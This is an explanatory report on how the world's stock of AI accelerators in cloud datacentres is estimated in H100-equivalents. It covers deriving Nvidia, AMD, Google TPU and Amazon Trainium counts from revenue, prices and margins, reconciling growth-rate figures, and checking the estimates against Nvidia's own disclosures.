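# Estimating the World's Stock of AI Accelerators in Cloud Datacentres, and the Problem of GPUs Used for Other Things

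## What is being counted, and in what unit

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do a very large number of multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia, the American company that sells the most AI computing power, calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from chips that drew images for computer games. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD still make both accelerators and gaming chips. Google designs the TPU and Amazon designs Trainium for their own datacentres, and Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese line. Gaming cards can also run AI models, but people who count accelerators normally leave them out.

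A cloud datacentre is a building or campus full of servers that the owner rents to others over the internet or uses to run its own online services. The few companies with very large clouds, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. An ordinary company's server room may contain the same Nvidia chips, but only that company uses them, and a home computer rarely has more than a gaming card.

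Nobody publishes a count of the accelerators in all these places. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the inputs to AI development and keeps an open database of chip sales by model and quarter.

Forecasters want to know how many AI chips exist because the number limits two things. The first is training, the process that sets a model's parameters. The number of chips, their speed and the time available limit how much arithmetic a training run can do. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. A million of them running for 100 days at 30% of that peak would do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1× per year since 2010, primarily because developers used larger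 clusters, which by then had passed 100,000 chips.

The number of accelerators also limits inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers. If one copy of a model occupies eight H100s, 16 million H100s could hold two million copies, each serving many users at once. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, particularly for AI agents that work through long documents and tasks.

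Both ceilings are well above what any single developer uses. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Dies and packages, flows and stocks

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, typically 300 mm across (IAPS, *How AI Chips Are Made*). They cut each wafer into rectangles called dies. One or more dies are then mounted next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that feeds data to the processor, to form a package. Customers buy packages, and Epoch counts them. Nvidia's B200 has two large dies in one package, so counting each die as a B200 would double the total.

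Shipments can also be confused with stock. Shipments are a flow, the number of chips sold or delivered over a period, while a stock is the number that exist on a given date. The sold stock is the sum of all shipments to date, and the operating stock is the chips that owners have installed and switched on. Epoch's totals are sold stock, because it aims to count delivered chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are online yet.

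### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in power that a plain count of them means little. Epoch therefore converts each model into a number of H100s, written H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (that chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak)

"Dense" means the speed without a hardware shortcut that skips zeros. Makers sometimes use this shortcut to advertise a higher figure. Epoch chose 8-bit numbers because AI companies now use them widely for both training and inference. The choice seldom matters much because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed on most chips.

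Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s come to 2.3 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives a rate of about 1.5 Amazon Trainium2s per H100e, so 1.4 million Trainium2s come to about 0.93 million H100e. The Amazon chips therefore have about 40% of the Google chips' total computing power, even though there are 40% more of them.

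The spread across all the chips in the database is wider still. These ratios come from dividing H100e by units in the version of the sales table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026:

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (for the Chinese market) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
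| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.33 |
| B200 and B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 |

Because the strongest chips have about seventeen times the computing power of the weakest, counting chips and counting H100e can show different trends. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1.07 million accelerators in the third quarter of 2024 and about 1.03 million a year later. Measured in H100e, however, quarterly shipments rose from 0.83 million to 2.37 million, because the B200 and B300 had largely replaced the H100. The difference was smaller for Google's TPUs. Venkat Somala and Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that TPU shipments grew about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled.

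H100e is still based on specifications on paper. The H200 gets the same rating as the H100 despite having more memory, which is a weakness for measuring inference, where memory often limits speed. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×.

### From chips sold to AI chips in the cloud

A figure for sales is some way from a figure for AI chips at work in cloud datacentres. The two are linked by an identity:

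AI stock in the cloud = cumulative shipments − chips not yet installed − retired chips − chips outside the cloud − chips doing non-AI work

The first two subtractions leave the operating stock. The last two remove chips outside cloud datacentres and chips used for work other than AI. Every term has to be in the same unit, and each chip may be subtracted only once. The American supercomputer El Capitan contains about 44,500 of AMD's MI300A accelerators, which are designed more for scientific computing than for AI. El Capitan is outside the commercial cloud and is used mainly for physics simulation, so its chips qualify for both of the last two subtractions and could easily be subtracted twice.

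Epoch's database covers shipments and makes no explicit deduction for retirements, on the grounds that sales have grown too fast for old chips to matter. Its January table supports this more strongly for H100e than for raw chip counts. Chips sold before 2024 make up about 15% of the units in the table but only about 9% of the H100e, so the totals would fall by only those percentages even if owners had scrapped every one of those chips.

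There is also some information on the cloud term. The five hyperscalers named above owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. If all of that counts as cloud, then server rooms, universities and government laboratories have to fit into the remaining 29%, along with the neoclouds and AI developers that own their chips. (Counting Meta stretches the word "cloud" a little, since most of its chips do Meta's own work.)

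One error makes the estimate too low rather than too high. Epoch tracks only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. The shipments term therefore omits chips from smaller designers.

### The headline totals

Epoch infers its figures from company revenue, chip prices, analysts' reports and the size of known datacentres. For a given chip in a given quarter, the top of its 90% interval (the range that Epoch thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value) is usually about twice the bottom.

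The series began on 8 January 2026, the release date given in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock of chips sold at more than 15 million H100e. At full load, those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, excluding cooling and the rest of the server. The rows of the table from later that month add up to 18.1 million H100e, but include only about the first month of the last quarter of 2025 for Nvidia and Google. By May, with data for the full year, Epoch AI estimated that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025.

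Not all of that was running. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, the operating stock at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it was about 12 million. The two figures differ by a full quarter's sales, which is a large share of the stock because the stock is growing so fast.

By coincidence, 20 million is also roughly the number of physical chips that the five designers had shipped by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The January table lists 20.7 million chips, which average a little under 0.9 H100e each because the many small TPUs and Trainiums lower the average while the newest Nvidia chips raise it. The chip count and the H100e total will diverge as chips worth more than two H100e make up more of the stock.

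Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists the sales database as last updated on 24 November 2026. Epoch's published growth rates give a rough total for that autumn. The sold stock rose from 16 million H100e in September 2025 to 20 million at the end of the year, so sales in the last quarter were about 4 million. If quarterly sales then grew at 2.5× per year, the next three quarters added about 5, 6 and 8 million, bringing the sold stock to around 39 million H100e at the end of September 2026. Multiplying the September 2025 stock by Li's 2.6× gives about 42 million, assuming the 2.6× applies to the total stock over roughly those twelve months. About 40 million H100e is a reasonable working figure, but it is an extrapolation, and the agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence because both rely on the same database.

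### Seven months or nine?

In January 2026 Epoch announced that global AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, gave a slower figure. Both figures describe the trend in H100e sold per quarter, but they start the trend at different points. The headlines make the first figure look like growth in total capacity and the second like growth in the amount added.

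Epoch AI got the 7-month figure by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, which gave growth of 3.3× per year, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. A growth factor of g per year means a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, which is 7.0 months for g = 3.3. If sales grow at a constant exponential rate, the accumulated stock eventually grows at the same rate, so the fit is then also a fair description of total capacity.

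Sales growth wasn't steady. In the January table, quarterly sales rose by a factor of 5.9, from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, as buyers rushed for the new H100 in the year after ChatGPT came out. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, sales grew by an average of about 2.6× per year. The October estimate starts in 2024, so it excludes the surge, and its growth rate is about 2.5× per year, which means sales doubled about every 9 months.

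Part of the difference may also come from when each company's data begin. Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the table only in the first quarter of 2024, when they account for 25% of the recorded H100e, so some of the jump from 2023 comes from adding companies to the table. Epoch considers the effect on the growth rate minimal, which is right if those three sold very little earlier. If they had held a similar share all along, the long fit would be nearer 3× than 3.3×, still well within Epoch's interval.

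An older series from Epoch AI, covering Nvidia alone since 2019, grew about 2.3× per year, which also makes 2023 look like the odd year out. Whether growth has slowed further since 2024 is unclear. Epoch AI sees some sign of it, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and it could reflect a lull between chip generations: Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the accounts to July 2026. (Yet another 7-month doubling is in circulation, for the capacity of the largest single datacentre. Epoch AI measures that one from August 2024, and it says nothing direct about the world total.)

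For a forecast that starts from late 2026, the 9-month figure is the better default because the longer fit extrapolates from a one-off surge. The choice matters because, over three years, growth of 3.3× per year multiplies quarterly sales by 36, while growth of 2.5× multiplies them by 16.

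## Working out Nvidia and AMD chip numbers from revenue

Nvidia reports its revenue each quarter, but not how many accelerators it has sold. Dividing its accelerator revenue by the price per chip gives an estimate of that number, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which revenue to count and what price to use. The same calculation works for AMD, but with more guesswork.

Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Nvidia's Data Center division, which covers all its mainstream AI chips and leaves out gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. The next step is to take away networking, meaning the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips to each other. Nvidia calls what remains "compute". A little of that is software and cloud rental, about $2 billion out of roughly $100 billion in 2024, so Epoch assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of it. The last steps split the hardware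 revenue among chip models and divide each model's share by its average selling price:

chips of one model = datacentre revenue × compute share × hardware share × model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average selling price

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and takes the name of the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2025 ran from about February 2024 to January 2025. Epoch interpolates to turn these periods into calendar quarters. The first four rows below are Epoch's, and the rest extend them with Nvidia's later results:

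| Period | Datacentre revenue ($ billion) | Compute revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (Feb 2022 to Jan 2023) | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| Fiscal 2024 (Feb 2023 to Jan 2024) | 47.5 | 38.9 |
| Fiscal 2025 (Feb 2024 to Jan 2025) | 115.3 | 102.3 |
| Feb to Oct 2025 | 131.4 | 111.0 |
| Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | about 62 | about 51 |
| Feb to Apr 2026 | 75.2 | 60.4 |
| May to Jul 2026 | 89.0 | 70 to 71 (estimate) |
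| Aug to Oct 2026 | 107.6 | 82 to 86 (estimate) |

The figures in the row ending in January 2026 are estimates, calculated backwards from the growth rates Nvidia gave for the following quarter. The compute figure for fiscal 2023 is also an estimate, because Nvidia did not publish a networking figure that year and Epoch assumed that compute was 75% of the total. Slightly more than half of the datacentre revenue in the table came in after October 2025.

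### Nvidia's new reporting categories

The last two compute figures are estimates because Nvidia has changed its categories. In its results for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced two "market platforms", Data Center and Edge Computing. It now divides Data Center into Hyperscale (public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies) and ACIE (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise). According to Futuriom's *NVIDIA Posts Strong Earnings, But Investors Balk* (2026), these categories replace the old split between compute and networking. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, still gave compute and networking figures for that quarter on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), for analysts to use in their models.

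Compute was 80% of datacentre revenue in that quarter, down from about 82% in the one before. The upper estimates in the table assume it stays at 80%, and the lower ones assume it keeps falling by two percentage points a quarter. By October 2026 the two estimates differ by about $4 billion, or 5%, and the gap will widen each quarter until there is a new figure.

Nvidia's Hyperscale and ACIE categories group revenue by customer, so they don't separate GPU sales from switch sales. They are more useful for working out who has the chips, since Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia adopted them to distinguish the large cloud companies from AI-native clouds, government-backed projects and companies with their own server rooms. In the quarter to October 2026, Hyperscale brought in $60.1 billion and ACIE $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

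Losing the split between compute and networking revenue matters more than it would have a few years ago. In the year to April 2026, Nvidia's compute revenue grew 77%, while its networking revenue nearly tripled. Total datacentre revenue grew 92%, so using it as a proxy for chip sales would have overstated their growth.

CPUs are a newer complication, because Nvidia has counted them as part of compute revenue. Kress expected nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue during the year. If compute revenue for fiscal 2027 comes to about $315 billion, CPUs would make up around 6% of it, a larger share than software and cloud. Nvidia sells many of its CPUs in the same systems as its GPUs, and the price per GPU that Epoch uses for those systems already includes them, so only CPUs sold separately would inflate the count.

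The method also assumes that Nvidia's accounts are accurate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* relayed press reports in November 2026 that US securities regulators were looking into the company's accounting. The inquiry was at an early stage, its focus was unclear and it could end without charges, so it is no reason to adjust the figures yet. But the estimated chip count is proportional to revenue, so if Nvidia had to revise a quarter's compute revenue down by 5%, the estimate for that quarter would also fall by 5%.

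### Splitting the revenue by model

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish sales by chip, but its executives drop hints when they present results. They said, for example, that A100 revenue was "declining sequentially" in 2023, and that Blackwell, the generation of the B200 and B300, was nearly 70% of datacentre compute in the quarter to April 2025. From remarks like these, Epoch AI estimated each model's share, and from press and analyst reports a price range:

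| Chip | Approximate share of revenue | Price range per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Dominant until late 2022 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 80% in 2023 and 2024 | $27,000–35,000 in 2023; $25,000–32,000 in 2024; $22,000–30,000 in 2025 |
| H800 (for China) | 20% until late 2023, together with the A800 | $25,000–35,000 |
| H20 (for China) | 13% from Feb 2024 to Apr 2025 | $10,000–15,000 in 2024; $10,000–13,000 in 2025 |
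| B200 | Majority by mid-2025 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | Majority by late 2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

(The A800 was a version of the A100 for China and sold for about $10,000. Epoch sets the share of lower-grade datacentre cards such as the L40 to zero.)

The quarter that ended in January 2025 is a simple example because Nvidia reported its Blackwell revenue, about $11 billion. Nearly all the Blackwell chips at that point were B200s. Nvidia therefore sold roughly 262,000 Blackwell chips if the average price was $42,000, or 333,000 if it was $33,000. That is about 0.66 to 0.84 million H100e.

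The quarter to October 2026 is harder to estimate. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported the first large sales of Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell. If all $20 billion counts as compute, $62 billion to $66 billion of compute revenue remains. If nearly all of that came from B300s, the price range in the table gives 1.3 to 1.7 million of them. Rubin's price is unknown. At an assumed $50,000 per package, $20 billion would buy 400,000 packages, and at $70,000 fewer than 290,000. Shilov also reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, so price ranges from 2025 will go out of date.

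### What happens without the corrections

Someone in a hurry might take all of Nvidia's datacentre revenue from February 2022 to October 2025, about $309 billion, and divide it by $25,000, a commonly quoted price for an H100. The answer is more than 12 million chips. Epoch's inputs lead to about 9 million:

| Calculation | Revenue ($ billion) | Chips (million) |
|---|---|---|
| All datacentre revenue at $25,000 | 309 | 12.4 |
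| Without networking | 264 | 10.5 |
| Without software and cloud (taken as 3%) | 256 | 10.2 |
| With a separate price for each model | 256 | about 9 |

Excluding networking revenue is the largest correction. It removes $46 billion from the revenue total and 1.8 million chips that would otherwise be counted by mistake. Excluding software and cloud revenue removes only about 0.3 million chips.

The last row combines large errors that partly cancel. Blackwell revenue up to October 2025 was about $100 billion, which at $25,000 per chip would be 4 million chips instead of Epoch's 2.5 million. Using $25,000 for the H100 and H200 adds another 0.7 million or so. But the A100 and the H20 cost around half of $25,000, so the flat price misses roughly a million of those. The net error depends on the period. A flat $25,000 would give a count much too low for 2022, when most of the chips were A100s, and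 far too high for 2026.

### Why the price is uncertain

Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the eight GPUs in an H100 server at $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. The formula should use the compute revenue Nvidia receives per GPU, which depends on who builds the server. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers and keep the revenue from the other parts. A 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI put Nvidia's own H100 servers at 20% of its datacentre revenue, which would make the non-GPU parts less than 10% of that revenue.

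Most Blackwell chips come bundled in a rack, the NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. SemiAnalysis put the price of a B200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of that money goes to Nvidia's networking business, which made up 18% of its datacentre revenue at the time. Epoch treats 18% as a rough upper limit on networking's share of the rack price. Subtracting it from the SemiAnalysis prices leaves about $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Epoch settled on $35,000 to $40,000, then stretched the range to $33,000–42,000 in what it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening".

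Large buyers also pay less. In public listings collected by Epoch, H100 servers cost about $35,000 per GPU, but by 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that hyperscalers were paying about $190,000 for an eight-GPU server, or under $24,000 per GPU including the rest of the server. Apple, which isn't a very large buyer of AI hardware, reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for the later B300 racks. Because hyperscalers buy so many of the chips, using list prices would make the count too low.

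Average prices are harder to estimate when an upgraded chip shares a name or category with an older one. Nvidia has never separated H200 sales from H100 sales, but the H200 has 141 GB of high-bandwidth memory and the H100 has 80 GB. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000. If Nvidia keeps its usual gross margin of about 75%, that adds about $4,000 to the price ($1,000 divided by 0.25), a sixth of the price of a $24,000 chip. At least one analyst expected the H200 to make up most sales of the Hopper generation, which includes both chips, from the second half of 2024. The B300 raises the same problem because it has about 100 GB more memory than the B200, which would add around $6,000 to the price.

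Mistaking Nvidia's Chinese versions for H100s can make an estimate too low in chips and too high in computing power. Reuters reported an analysts' estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. Dividing $12 billion by an H100 price of about $28,000 gives 430,000 chips, or 430,000 H100e. At 0.15 H100e each, a million H20s provide 150,000 H100e. The error matters less for recent quarters because the United States banned H20 exports in April 2025. It later approved licences for the H200, but Kress said on Nvidia's May 2026 earnings call that they had yet to produce any revenue.

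### From input ranges to a 90% interval

Monte Carlo simulation combines the many uncertain inputs into one estimate. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the best estimate, and the results left after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% give the 90% interval. Putting the worst value of every input into the formula would give a range that is much too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

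The price ranges alone are too narrow to explain intervals in which the top is about twice the bottom. The B300's runs from $38,000 to $49,000, a ratio of 1.29. Most of the rest has to come from the split between models, which is hardest to judge when a new chip is replacing an old one. Nvidia said it had sold "tens of billions" of dollars' worth of B300s by July 2025, which Epoch AI read as perhaps half of Blackwell. Suppose the true share was somewhere between 35% and 65%, a ratio of 1.86. If the two inputs are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the ratio W for the number of chips comes from:

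(ln W)² = (ln 1.86)² + (ln 1.29)²

This gives W = 1.95, so the top of the interval is about twice the bottom. Multiplying the extremes would have given 2.4.

The interval for Nvidia's total should be narrower than that. Revenue that Epoch wrongly assigns to the B300 comes out of the B200's share, so one count is too high and the other too low, and much of the error disappears when they are added. Price errors don't cancel this way. If the assumed price of a B300 is 10% too high in one quarter, it is probably too high in the next as well, so adding more quarters won't average out the error.

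A simulation also accounts only for the uncertainties built into it. Detecting that an assumed price range is too high or too low requires a figure from outside the model.

### Checking the model against Huang's figures

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided such a figure in late 2025. He said that, outside China, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion and shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs up to October of that year. Small print on the slide read "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". Huang was counting dies, so the 6 million GPUs were 3 million packages, and an NVL72 rack would count as 144 GPUs.

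| Sold up to October 2025, excluding Chinese versions | Huang's figure (million packages) | Epoch's model (million packages) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3.0 | 2.54 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.84 |

The totals differ by only 2%, but the model has too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells. Because a Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100e, the model falls 7% short in H100e, with 10.7 million against 11.6 million from Huang's figures. Missing the small print and treating the 6 million as packages would be a much worse error, giving 19.2 million H100e, about 65% too many.

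The Hopper comparison is also not an independent test, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Higher prices lower the estimated count, bringing it closer to his 4 million. The Blackwell estimate, which is about 15% too low, is better evidence of how far off the method can be.

The model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, and rounding is unlikely to explain why the chief executive announced 6 million. Epoch notes that the head of a listed company is more likely to round down.

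The model may well have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but that can't fully explain why its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count low. One sign of misassigned revenue is that Epoch's Hopper total, about $126 billion, is above the $100 billion Huang gave. But adding 460,000 Blackwells at the model's average price of about $39,000 would take $18 billion. Subtracting software, the H20 and Blackwell from compute revenue for February to October 2025 leaves only about $14 billion for Hopper. Even moving all of that to Blackwell would not close the gap, and Nvidia said Hopper sales rose during that period.

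Some of the extra $26 billion of Hopper revenue may be unrelated to Blackwell and come from server parts, software, A100s or L40s. Epoch doubts that L40s account for much of it, since one analyst expected only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023.

Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell variants than Epoch assumes, though the evidence is mostly against this. Epoch uses the prices of chips in the large rack systems. B200s and B300s outside those systems cost slightly less, and the B100 is a weaker and cheaper chip. A larger share of these would raise the number of chips but lower their average computing power, so the shortfall in H100e would be smaller than it looks. But Nvidia said that by April 2025 hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. Epoch worked out that this rate would bring in $26 billion to $39 billion a quarter, and all of Nvidia's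 datacentre revenue in the next quarter was $41 billion, which doesn't leave much for other products.

The prices themselves are probably the main cause of the discrepancy. Dividing the model's $100 billion of Blackwell revenue by Huang's 3 million packages gives about $33,000 each, which is at the bottom of Epoch's range for the B200 and below its range for the B300. That price is plausible. HSBC estimated that a unit with two B200s and a CPU would sell for $60,000 to $70,000, or $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU. Epoch's own breakdown puts the cost of making a B200 at about $6,400, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a gross margin of 75% to 80%. Epoch has not resolved the discrepancy. If its prices are still too high by the same proportion, its later Blackwell counts should be about 18% higher.

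It can still be unclear whether Nvidia's GPU counts refer to dies or packages. In May 2026 Kress said that Amazon's cloud business would add more than 1 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, starting that year, but she didn't say which unit she meant. If she was counting dies, as Huang did, Amazon will get more than 500,000 packages.

### AMD

AMD's accounts are harder to use because its datacentre revenue combines its AI accelerators, which it calls Instinct, with its EPYC server processors, and it seldom says how much came from each. Epoch AI relies on two statements from AMD, that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that sales of its MI300 accelerators passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Datacentre revenue for 2024 was $12.6 billion, so accelerators made up about 40% or slightly more. Epoch assumes that their share rose steadily from about 30% in the first quarter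 to 47% in the last.

El Capitan's 44,500 MI300A chips cost $6,000 to $7,500 each, or about $0.3 billion. Most of the remaining $4.7 billion in 2024 revenue came from the MI300X, for which Epoch uses a price range of $10,000 to $15,000 (Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000). That makes roughly 310,000 to 470,000 chips, or 360,000 to 510,000 with El Capitan's.

For 2025, Epoch had no annual figure to constrain its quarterly estimates, and accelerators' share of AMD's datacentre revenue was changing. New American export controls in April stopped sales of the MI308, AMD's version for China, and led to an $800 million charge. Demand for the new MI325X was also weak. Epoch estimates that accelerators made up 25% to 40% of AMD's datacentre revenue in the second quarter, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, and 40% to 53% in the third, when the MI350 series raised the share. Its price range for the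 MI325X, $10,000 to $20,000, is wide because weak demand may have forced AMD to offer large discounts.

AMD's count is much less certain than Nvidia's in percentage terms, but this uncertainty has little effect on the world total because AMD sells so much less. Even the top of AMD's 2024 range, 510,000 chips, is less than 0.7 million H100e, or about 3% of the 20 million H100e that all designers had sold by the end of 2025.

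## Counting chips that companies design for themselves

Nvidia records a sale when Microsoft buys an H100, so dividing Nvidia's revenue by the price per chip can give an estimate of how many it sold. This is harder for TPUs, because Google pays a supplier for the chips and then uses them or rents them out, without any sale of accelerators on the open market. The only revenue to divide is the supplier's, which also covers other products and customers, and the two companies agree the price in private.

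A cloud company's revenue from its own chips is a poor substitute for a count of them. Amazon's custom chip business had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue by December 2026, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), and SemiAnalysis has estimated that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. Dividing the revenue by that cost gives more than 6 million chips a year, which is not a meaningful count because the business also includes Graviton processors and Nitro networking chips, and because customers rent Trainium, so each chip brings in revenue every month. Amazon does not plan to offer Trainium outside its own cloud until the end of 2027, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

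### Google's TPUs

Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore starts from Broadcom's accounts:

TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × custom-chip share × Google's share ÷ average price per TPU

In fiscal 2024 Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion, including networking chips. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up roughly 65% to 70% of this revenue, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year, which it disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google, or slightly more if Meta spent some of its money on other products.

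The 2025 figure is less certain. Broadcom had $20 billion of AI chip revenue, about $13 billion of it from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI put Google's share at around 90%, or $12 billion. Raising the 2024 figure by about 75%, the growth in Google's capital spending, gives $12 billion to $13 billion. That calculation assumes that TPU purchases grew as fast as the rest of Google's capital spending, including buildings.

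To get a price, Epoch adds up what each TPU costs to make. The price of a wafer, the size of the die and the proportion of dies that work give the cost of the processor. Memory, TSMC's packaging, and the circuit board, power parts and testing make up the rest. Broadcom's gross margin then turns cost into price:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | Chips per $1 billion |
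|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 370,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 167,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 244,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 83,000 |

The last column divides $1 billion by the median price.

The margin contributes more to the uncertainty than the production cost does. Epoch uses a margin of 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the bottom of that range and about $14,300 at the top, a difference of 43%, while the range for the v7's production cost spans only 20%. UBS estimated a margin of 55%. When someone on an earnings call in early 2026 suggested 45% to 50%, Tan rejected it and said margins on AI chips would be close to those on Broadcom's other semiconductors. Epoch took this to mean 60% to 65%.

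Outside price estimates for the three older chips are close to those in the table. For the v7, one research firm estimated $8,000, while two other reports gave $12,000 and $13,000. If $8,000 is right, Google gets 50% more v7s for its money than Epoch estimates.

The last step is to split the spending between generations. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the $12 billion for 2025 went on v5ps, 50% on v6es and 20% on v7s. Google would then have bought about 2.3 million chips. Moving 20% of the total spending from v6es to v7s would lower that to 1.9 million. Google publishes little about the real mix, so Epoch relies on launch dates, industry reports and conversations with experts. The experts told Epoch that TPU production switches quickly from one chip to its successor, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters.

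That advice led to a large revision. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the model began to assume an earlier shift to new TPU generations and slightly lower margins for Broadcom. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but their estimated computing power by 36%. A billion dollars buys more than four times as many v5es as v7s, but the v7s have about 2.6 times the total computing power.

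By late 2026 the v7 was the main product. Somala and You estimated roughly 800,000 TPUs for the third quarter. Together these amounted to 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 per chip, up from about 2.1 the previous quarter.

Broadcom's more recent results give a rough check. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, which ended around the start of August, and it forecast $21.7 billion for the next, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. HSBC expected Google to account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. If custom chips make up 65% to 70% of AI chip revenue and the price per TPU is $12,000, the fiscal quarter comes to between 710,000 and 760,000 TPUs. The calendar quarter, which includes two months of the higher forecast, comes to between 850,000 and 910,000. The 800,000 figure falls between these ranges. Epoch's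 model uses much the same inputs, so the check would catch an arithmetic error but not a wrong price.

Some production forecasts for 2026 look too high. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, reported that they had jumped from about 2 million TPUs to about 4 million. On Somala and You's figures, shipments in the second and third quarters totalled about 1.3 million. If shipments grew by another 65% in the fourth quarter, that quarter would add 1.3 million more. Reaching 4 million would then require 1.4 million in the first quarter, more than in the second and third combined. Factories make chips some time before Broadcom ships them, which may explain part of the gap.

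Broadcom's revenue is also becoming a less complete guide to the number of TPUs, because MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is due to supply some of them from late 2026. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* explained that Google will buy the memory for these chips itself, to avoid the 15% to 20% markup that Broadcom charges on memory. Adding MediaTek's revenue and dividing the total by the old price per chip would still undercount TPUs, because that price includes memory, which MediaTek won't be selling.

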